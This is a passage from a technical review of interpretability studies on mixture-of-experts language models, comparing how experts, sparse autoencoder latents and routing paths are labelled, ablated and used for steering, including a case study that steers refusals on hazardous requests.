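Herbst and colleagues tested written labels on standard experts, choosing ten at random from each of three OLMoE layers. For each expert, they had a language model write 20 test sentences from the expert's label alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should act, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

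They then computed each expert's direct contribution to the target word's logit, the raw score the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. This is roughly the dot product of what the expert adds to the residual stream with the target word's output vector. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the top eight. In 80% of cases, the router didn't select the expert on control sentences written for other experts.

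The 80% figure is not strong evidence of selectivity, because with an even load any OLMoE expert would be absent from 87.5% of tokens. Ranking in the top eight is also easy, since only eight experts run and any with a positive contribution qualifies. The better evidence is that the router consistently selected the expert on its own sentences and that the expert often ranked first. Those sentences were new and written from the label, so they fairly test whether the label predicts when the expert is active and which words it favours.

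Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but it measures attribution, since they never removed the expert. Suppose the expert adds 2 to the logit of "room", and a later layer would add the same 2 if the expert were missing. Removing the expert would leave the logit unchanged, but attribution would still assign the expert an effect of 2. Attribution also leaves out the expert's effects through later layers, an omission that probably matters most for the experts in layer 4.

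Studies that removed experts from standard mixtures had less clear results. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looks for the experts behind single facts, using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Deactivating the experts found for a question disrupted the answer much more often than deactivating random ones, though far from always. It was noticeably less effective on questions that the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, perhaps because the model stores widely available facts more robustly.

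In an especially good control, the study also deactivated experts that the method had found for a different question. This was only 2 or 3 percentage points more disruptive than removing experts at random, so the method wasn't just finding experts that every answer depends on. Random removal also did noticeable damage, so a deletion result can be misleading without that baseline.

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* tested a 218-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, following a plan fixed in advance. It compared removing selected experts with removing matched random sets, and varied the texts, the measure and the statistical threshold. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared under these checks. This is evidence against assuming that ordinary training gives experts separable functions, and it makes Monet's selective deletions look more like a result of Monet's design.

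### Tracing and steering native coordinates

Mankash and colleagues tested how MoWE's separate output coordinates affect ablations in a small artificial task, where the model had to infer which of 32 hidden causes produced each example. Standard and MoWE routers separated the causes about equally well. Setting four neighbouring coordinates to zero harmed predictions for fewer causes in MoWE than in the standard mixture. However, the comparison favours MoWE because those four coordinates belong to a single expert in MoWE but not in the standard model. Removing a whole standard expert might have been just as selective.

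Their language-model case study starts from the prompt "A right angle is 90", which MoWE continues with "degrees" with probability 0.715. At the last token, 722 coordinates are active across the 19 layers. The researchers set each one to zero and recorded the effect on every later coordinate and on the logit of "degrees". From these effects and the existing labels, they picked a path of four coordinates in layers 3, 7, 8 and 13, with labels such as "numeric literals" and "measurements and distances". Each link was stronger than at least 95% of the alternatives from the same layer.

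Setting all four to zero lowered the logit of "degrees" by 1.79. For 1,000 random groups of active coordinates from the same layers, 95% of the drops were below 0.148.

The probability of "degrees" fell only to 0.670, although the 1.79 drop in its logit would have reduced it to about 0.30 if every other token's logit had stayed the same. The logits of competing tokens must therefore have fallen nearly as much, leaving "degrees" only about 0.2 lower relative to them. The four coordinates have an unusually large effect on the output, but most of it isn't specific to the word they are supposed to explain.

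The researchers then multiplied the seven largest positive coordinate values from the angle prompt by 1.5 and added them to the prompt "A rectangle has four". The top prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees", which had ranked 166th. None of 500 random sets with the same values in the same layers did this. The probability of "sides" fell from 0.226 to 0.007, but "degrees" reached only 0.098, so the intervention suppressed the original answer more effectively than it established a new one.

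Mankash and colleagues chose this prompt family from 76 candidates and the path after seeing the effects. They report the first multiplier that worked. They note that their p-values don't correct for this selection.

In a second case study, the researchers gave the model a request for bomb-making instructions and the beginning of a refusal, "I apologize, but I am", and stored the seven largest coordinate values at the last token. They then added this fixed pattern to 100 new hazardous requests, where the reply so far was just "I am". The number of requests with a next token typical of a refusal, such as "unable" or "not", rose from 0 to 100. Reversing the signs of the seven values removed the effect, and random patterns with the same values produced 6.8 refusals on average.

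The same procedure failed on the dense model, which refused two requests before the change and two after. This supports the idea that a few MoWE coordinates carry more usable information than a few dense ones. A dense layer spreads its output over all 768 coordinates, so seven of them may capture too little of it.

Mankash and colleagues also combined the pattern with a detector that uses 15 coordinates to determine when to apply it. Together, they produced refusals for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. Every successful change produced the single word "not". Six of the pattern's seven coordinates have labels about negation, auxiliary verbs and similar function words, which suggests that the pattern completes the phrase "I am not" and has little to do with danger. Nobody checked how the sentence continued, so "I am not" could have begun either a refusal or a disclaimer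 before the instructions.

The most useful missing baseline is an SAE. Mankash and colleagues had already fitted dictionaries to the same layer outputs in both models, so they could have stored seven latents instead of seven coordinates. Without that test, the case studies show that native coordinates can work as controls, but not that they work better than latents.

One-neuron experts allow similar interventions. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) infers an expert's function from the words that its output direction promotes, then uses the expert to steer the model. The effects of two experts were almost additive when the experts were in different layers, but experts in the same layer interfered with each other. Researchers who test two experts from the same layer separately therefore can't assume that their joint effect is the sum of the two.

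### Steering with latents

There is more evidence on steering with SAE latents, and it is more contested. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making Gemma 2 2B and 9B write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this and reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. One change in its evaluation is that it tries 20 steering strengths, from 100 to 575, and picks the best one for each latent and its label, on the grounds that different latents need different amounts. This is reasonable, because a strength that has little effect with one latent may produce nonsense with another. But prompting has no such setting to tune. Unless the final scores come from instructions that weren't used to pick the strength,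 taking the best of 20 attempts gives the SAE an advantage through luck alone.

A steering score depends on the latent, its label and the steering strength together, which makes the two results easier to reconcile. A latent with the wrong label will fail to produce the labelled concept even if it steers the model well. *Steering LLMs?* treats this as an advantage, since successful steering then confirms the label. Testing labels by steering also avoids a weakness of labels based on top-activating examples, which can reflect quirks of the text collection.

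Prompting did best in AxBench, but this matters little for choosing between experts and latents because prompting, like an ordinary probe, provides no units for analysing a model. Comparing experts with latents in the same test would be more relevant, but AxBench didn't include experts.

Oldfield and colleagues did steer experts and latents side by side, though their Mixture of Decoders experts are post-hoc units. They changed the layer's output y in these ways:

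transcoder latent: y + λdₙ

Mixture of Decoders expert: y + λWₙz

They set λ to 100, took the first 100 units of each kind, and generated ten short continuations of "Let's talk about" for each unit. Two language models rated how strongly each unit's ten texts shared a theme or pattern, and how fluent they were. The experts were competitive with the latents and showed a similar trade-off between the two ratings.

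The setting is well matched, but the same λ can produce pushes of different sizes. If dₙ has length 1 and Wₙz has length 3, the expert's push is three times as large. The judges also looked for any common pattern without seeing a label. A large push in a random direction might produce such a pattern too, for instance by making the model repeat itself. The test therefore shows that both kinds of unit have consistent effects, but not whether anyone could have predicted those effects from a description.

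### A fairer comparison

Oldfield and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of experts and latents, and Monet's deletions are a fair test of Monet's own experts. None of these studies removed both native experts and latents from the same model.

OLMoE would be a suitable model for this test, with a transcoder fitted to one of its layers. Subtracting an expert's contribution, gE(x), or a latent's, zd, from the layer's real output removes that unit exactly and keeps the transcoder's error in place. The removals should also be of similar size. If an expert adds a vector of length 3 and each latent adds one of length 1, nine latents at right angles to one another would be needed to match the expert. Each removal needs two controls: removing other units active on the same token, and subtracting a random vector of the same length.

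To test the labels themselves, researchers should ask a judge who has seen only a unit's label to predict, before the ablation is run, which words it will make less likely. They can then score the predictions on new texts, using probabilities as well as logits, and repeat the test with the labels shuffled among units.

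## Describing experts with sparse autoencoder latents

Researchers can also use experts and latents together. An expert handles so much text that a short label easily misses part of what it does. A latent is narrower, but its label doesn't show which part of the model causes its activity. If researchers can work out which experts activate which latents, they can use the latents' labels to describe the experts and trace each latent's activity to particular experts.

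### Splitting a latent's value among the experts

The measure that Zhuo and colleagues use to compare experts' contributions makes this possible. The layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, and the SAE's encoder projects this sum onto the latent's direction w and adds a constant. An active latent's value is therefore the constant plus, for each selected expert, the routing weight times the projection of that expert's output onto w.

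Suppose three experts run with routing weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their projections are 4, 1 and −2, and the constant is −0.5. The three terms are 2.0, 0.3 and −0.4, and the latent's value is

2.0 + 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.4

Zhuo and colleagues count only the positive terms, which add up to 2.3. The first expert's share is 2.0/2.3, or 87%, the second's is 13%, and the third's is zero.

An expert with a share of zero can still affect the latent. Deleting the third expert's term would raise the latent's value from 1.4 to 1.8, a bigger change than the drop to 1.1 from deleting the second expert's term. Deleting the first expert's term would bring the sum to −0.6 and switch the latent off.

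The contribution fraction describes an expert's usual role. It is the expert's share of a latent, averaged over all the tokens on which that latent is active, with weak and strong activations counted equally. An expert dominates a latent if its fraction is at least 0.2. The fractions for each latent add up to 1, so at most five experts can dominate it.

### Which latents the experts of Qwen3 activate

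Zhuo and colleagues applied this method to three of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts for each token. They trained a separate SAE with 2²⁰ latents for each layer, kept 100 latents active per token, and measured the contributions on 1.5 billion new tokens.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latents with exactly one dominant expert | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
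| Latents with one or two | 89.9% | 85.1% | 92.7% |
| Latents with none | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Pairs of experts that dominate no latent in common | 37.8% | 40.5% | 37.5% |

Most latents thus depend mainly on one or two experts. To check whether uneven routing weights explain this, Zhuo and colleagues ranked the eight selected experts on each token separately by routing weight and by their share of each active latent. At layer 30, the average routing weight fell from 0.231 at the top rank to 0.074 at the bottom, whereas the average share fell from 0.512 to 0.005.

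That comparison overstates the experts' preferences for particular latents. Suppose two experts have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their outputs have length 1 and are at right angles. The layer's output is then (0.6, 0.4). The direction that responds most strongly to this output is the output's own, and the two experts contribute to that response in the ratio 0.36 to 0.16. The first expert's share is therefore 69%, higher than its weight of 60%, even though neither expert has a preference for particular latents.

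The same arithmetic applied to the average weights at layer 30 gives a top share of about 0.37, and differences in output length could raise that share further. The SAE keeps only the 100 strongest of a million latents, so it favours directions of this kind. The measured top share of 0.512 is still higher, but a better baseline would compute the shares for random directions that respond equally strongly to the same outputs.

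The average expert at layer 30 dominates about 9,200 latents. This is more than the 2²⁰/128 = 8,192 that each expert would have if the latents were divided equally, because some latents have two or more dominant experts. A latent's label can therefore often be traced to one expert, but no short label can cover all the latents an expert dominates.

The experts' sets of latents barely overlap, and on average about half of an expert's latents belong to no other expert's set. Small overlaps are unsurprising because most latents have only one or two dominant experts. The concentration of the overlap in a few pairs of experts is more informative. At layer 30, 10% of the pairs account for 78.5% of the shared latents, whereas randomly assigning latents to sets of equal size would spread the shared latents fairly evenly across pairs.

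### From latents to domains and subfields

Zhuo and colleagues labelled up to 2,000 latents from each expert's set at layer 30. They counted the words in those labels, and GPT-5.5 used the counts to write a label of at most nine words for the expert. In a further step, it sorted the 128 expert labels into domains, without a list of domains to choose from:

| Domain | Experts |
| --- | --- |
| Computing | 28 |
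| Text form, such as punctuation and page layout | 21 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 20 |
| Applied science | 18 |
| Language | 8 |
| Culture and recreation | 7 |
| Entities and identifiers | 7 |
| Commerce; safety and advice; society and law | 5 each |
| Time and place | 4 |

Experts in the same domain usually cover different subfields. Within computing, expert 50 handles Java and Android, and expert 57 handles front-end web code. Within mathematics, expert 1 handles geometry, and expert 76 handles arithmetic and polynomials. GPT-5.5 classified 86.7% of the sampled labels for expert 50 as concerning Java development, compared with 1.9% of labels drawn from the other experts. For experts 57, 1 and 76, between 59.1% and 78.6% of labels matched the expected theme, compared with 2.0% to 6.7% of labels drawn from other experts.

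Pairs of experts with unusually similar sets of latents tend to specialise in related subfields. Of the 20 most similar pairs at layer 30, 19 are in the same domain, compared with 12.8% of all pairs. For example, one pair handles punctuation and another handles text garbled by encoding errors.

These percentages count latents rather than tokens. A latent for an obscure Java library counts as much as one that is active a thousand times as often, so expert 50 could have mostly Java latents even if much of the text it processes is not Java. Zhuo and colleagues also made a word cloud for expert 72 from the tokens it receives, weighted by routing weight, and it was dominated by words such as "the", "and" and "of". The expert's role in algorithms was apparent from its latents' labels but not from the word cloud. One of these latents, for instance, is active only on the "<=" sign in a binary search.

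The same expert also handles exercise and health. Its full label is "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", and GPT-5.5 placed it under computing. Other labels combine Christian theology with role-playing games, and Python competitive programming with Star Wars. The table of domains doesn't show these combinations because each expert had to go in exactly one group.

### Experts with several unrelated roles

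Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that combinations of this kind are normal. They contrast the hypothesis of domain specialisation, in which an expert handles similar concepts such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, with that of superposed specialisation, in which an expert handles a collection of narrow, largely unrelated concepts.

Their main argument extends the theory of superposition from neurons to experts. Concepts that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, so it may be better for an expert to combine injuries with electronic components than with diseases. They also suggest that load balancing pushes the router to spread text on one subject across different experts, because it has to use every expert even when a small training batch covers only a few subjects. This argument seems weaker for OLMoE, whose 4-million-token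 batches probably cover many subjects.

To test the hypotheses, they found the 20 latents that best predicted the selection of each expert. They grouped the labels of these latents by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's latents occupied. If experts specialised by domain, each expert's latents would occupy one cluster. The average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Twenty latents chosen at random from 50 equal clusters would occupy 16.6 on average.

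The result is evidence against each expert having a single narrow subject, but neither reference point is quite fair. A legal expert might need latents for dates, citations and Latin phrases, which could fall into several clusters. The random figure assumes clusters of equal size. If five clusters held half the latents and the other 45 shared the rest equally, a random choice would occupy only 13.4 clusters on average. Some of the apparent coherence could therefore come from uneven cluster sizes.

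Lasy and colleagues then use the latents to write better descriptions of routing. An expert's margin is its router score minus the score it has to beat to be selected. For each latent, they estimate how much the margin would fall without that latent. If an expert's margin is 0.4 and a latent adds 0.5 to it, the expert would probably not be selected without that latent. They choose latents that add much more to an expert's margin on tokens the expert receives than on other tokens, and assign each latent to at most one expert.

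The method keeps 45 latents per expert. For each latent, an explainer receives some texts on which both the latent and the expert are active, and others on which the latent is active but the router doesn't select the expert. The explainer then merges the patterns into one description of the expert. The description of one expert in gpt-oss-20b covers words for injuries, code and technical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components.

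A judge then used each description to classify 15 passages that contained tokens for the expert and 85 that did not:

| Source of the description | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| The method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| A list of the expert's most frequent tokens, used without a judge | 0.299 | 0.342 |

RouterInterp's score on gpt-oss-20b is about 65% higher than the token list's, but the token list is a weak baseline. The gain is only about 18% over descriptions that a language model wrote from the expert's texts without latents, which scored 0.417. A judge that answered yes to every passage would score 0.26. In a version with slightly sparser SAEs, precision was 0.47, so more than half of the judge's yes answers were wrong. The descriptions also get longer as the method uses more latents, and part of the better score comes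 from that added detail.

### Routes through several layers

If an expert has several roles, the experts chosen in other layers might show which role it is performing. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) therefore proposes using a token's route as the unit of analysis. A route is the list of the highest-scoring experts in several consecutive layers, one per layer.

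Ye and colleagues first split a router's input vector into control, the part that can affect which experts the router selects, and content, the part that can't. For example, if a router's weights use only the first two of three coordinates, the vector (2, 1, 5) splits into control (2, 1, 0) and content (0, 0, 5). They compute the split from the router's weight matrix, so it requires no training. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, control covers at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions.

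Across six models, control predicted the top expert in the same layer about 99% of the time, but the top expert in the next layer only about 35% of the time. Content predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that each layer sorts tokens differently and that experts change the content to prepare the next layer's routing. If so, the sequence of experts chosen for a token could describe it precisely, even though each choice is coarse.

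In a trace of about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same route often had related meanings. One route contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea, and another contained brand names in several languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons followed visibly different routes depending on whether they introduced a list, marked a type in Python or separated hours from minutes.

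Ye and colleagues' quantitative test is less direct. They divided the tokens at each layer into 32 clusters, based on control alone, content alone or the full vector, and then grouped tokens that stayed in the same clusters through all nine layers. About 95% of the groups were interpretable whichever of the three they used. Groups based on control contained 4.3 different tokens per ten examples, compared with 1.1 for content and 1.4 for the full vector. Control therefore grouped different words by a shared meaning or function, while content mostly grouped repetitions of one word.

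The test used clusters of vectors instead of actual routes, and it did not include a random subspace of the same size as a control. A 32-dimensional summary might produce more varied groups simply because it discards much information about individual words. It would also help to know how many tokens share a route with another token, because nine choices, each among 32 experts, allow about 35 trillion routes.

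More basically, routes have no output of their own, unlike experts and latents. An expert or a latent adds a vector to the residual stream or to a reconstruction of it, and a researcher can subtract that vector. A route also includes only one of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b selects in each layer. Researchers can use routes to classify tokens by how the model processes them, but to explain a prediction they still need the contributions of the experts along the route.

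### Whether the accounts of specialisation conflict

The studies used different evidence to decide what an expert does:

| Study | Evidence used | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Herbst and colleagues | the passages where the expert's contribution is longest | one fine-grained task |
| Zhuo and colleagues | the expert's share of each latent in the layer's output | thousands of latents, often with one or two main themes |
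| Lasy and colleagues | latents that predict when the router selects the expert | several unrelated roles |
| Ye and colleagues | the top expert in each of nine layers | experts have mixed roles, but routes are specific |

Much of the disagreement comes from these choices. For example, an expert could make large contributions only when it closes LaTeX brackets, and small contributions to many other kinds of text. It would appear to do one task if judged by the passages where it contributes most, but several if judged by all the text routed to it. Herbst and colleagues also say they don't claim experts are entirely monosemantic.

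Results on OLMoE, which both groups tested, show the difference. Most labels from Herbst and colleagues scored above 0.8 on other top passages. Lasy and colleagues used the same labelling method but tested the labels on ordinary routed passages, where the average score was 0.305 and 19% of the descriptions scored zero because they were too narrow. Narrow coverage explains only part of the drop, because the second test also had far more negative passages and its judge required the context to match as well as the token.

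The accounts conflict if someone takes the label from the strongest passages as a description of everything the expert does. The low scores on ordinary passages count against that reading, but Lasy and colleagues include every token that the router sends to an expert, even if the expert's output is close to zero. Researchers could settle the question by measuring what share of an expert's total contribution falls on tokens that fit its main label. A share of 90% would support the view that the expert has one task, even if the router also sends it many unrelated tokens, while 10% would support superposed specialisation.

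Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, give a reason to expect something in between. They studied neurons inside experts in six models, using several kinds of text, such as code, medicine, mathematics and Chinese. They scored each neuron by the overall size of its weighted contribution and took the top 6.25% in each layer for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%.

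Part of the overlap could arise because similar texts use the same experts. To remove this effect, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert had the same number of top neurons but they were chosen at random. For instance, if two medical samples each have 100 top neurons in an expert with 768, random choice would give them about 13 in common. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than this baseline, depending on the model. Some neurons within an expert therefore serve particular kinds of text.

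These neurons are still unevenly distributed among the experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts with more neurons than expected for a given kind of text made up 16% of the layer's experts but held 83% of the neurons selected only for that kind. The router also sent these experts more of the matching text. An expert can therefore lean towards one domain while its neurons serve several, which fits both the recognisable themes Zhuo and colleagues found and the mixed roles Lasy and colleagues describe.

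A model may also divide up roles differently than people would. Wang and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect a router's measure of similarity to match human categories unless it is trained to. Two subjects that look unrelated to a person might need the same operation. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by meaning or by the computation those inputs need.

### What the descriptions inherit from the SAE

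A latent's value can be split exactly among experts for any direction w, so an exact split doesn't validate the latents. At layer 30, where Zhuo and colleagues labelled the experts, the SAE left 25.1% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 12.6% at layer 4 and 7.6% at layer 46. An expert that contributed mostly to the unexplained part of the output could receive a misleading label.

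SAE quality affected RouterInterp too. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where reconstruction was worst, latents predicted routing with an average F1 of 0.439, compared with 0.559 for the same number of raw residual-stream entries. Latents did better in the other four layers tested, with the largest gap in layer 20 (0.789 versus 0.630). Researchers can use this comparison to check whether latents suit a given router before describing its experts with them.

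The size of an expert's set also depends on how finely the SAE divides each concept. If one SAE has a single latent for Java imports and another has fifty, the Java expert will seem to have many more responsibilities in the second. The expert's label may change too, even though the model is the same. Zhuo and colleagues used one SAE per layer, so their results don't show how much the labels would vary between SAEs.

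The SAEs' training text also matters. One quarter of it was reasoning examples and one eighth was instruction-following examples. A mixture with more code would probably produce more code latents, and more experts might then look like code experts. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that computing and mathematics have so many experts because they were common in Qwen3's training data. They call this a conjecture because Qwen3's developers haven't disclosed that data's mixture.

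A description of an expert also applies only to a particular version of the model. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons by importance kept changing during pre-training, even when the ranking of experts looked stable. In OLMoE, the neuron rankings at the first and last pre-training checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.337. Later fine-tuning changed the rankings much less. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* used SAE latents to track experts' specialisation and found that it didn't rise steadily during training. It is therefore usually better to label experts after pre-training has finished.

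None of these studies tested the expert boundaries by regrouping the neurons and repeating the whole analysis. The baseline from Zhou and colleagues comes closest, but it concerns where important neurons lie, not whether real experts get better labels than other groups of neurons would.

A complete shuffle would be too weak a baseline. Nearly every group would be active on every token, as in the shuffled Gemma layer earlier, so few groups would contribute a fifth of any latent's value. Real experts would look better simply because only eight run at once.

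As a harder control, researchers could take pairs of experts that the router often selects together and swap half of the neurons between them, leaving each neuron's routing weight unchanged. The mixed groups would still be inactive on most tokens. Researchers could then recompute the contribution fractions, write new labels and test the labels on new texts. If the mixed groups scored as well as the real experts, the boundaries between experts would matter less than the fact that the router often selects certain neurons together.
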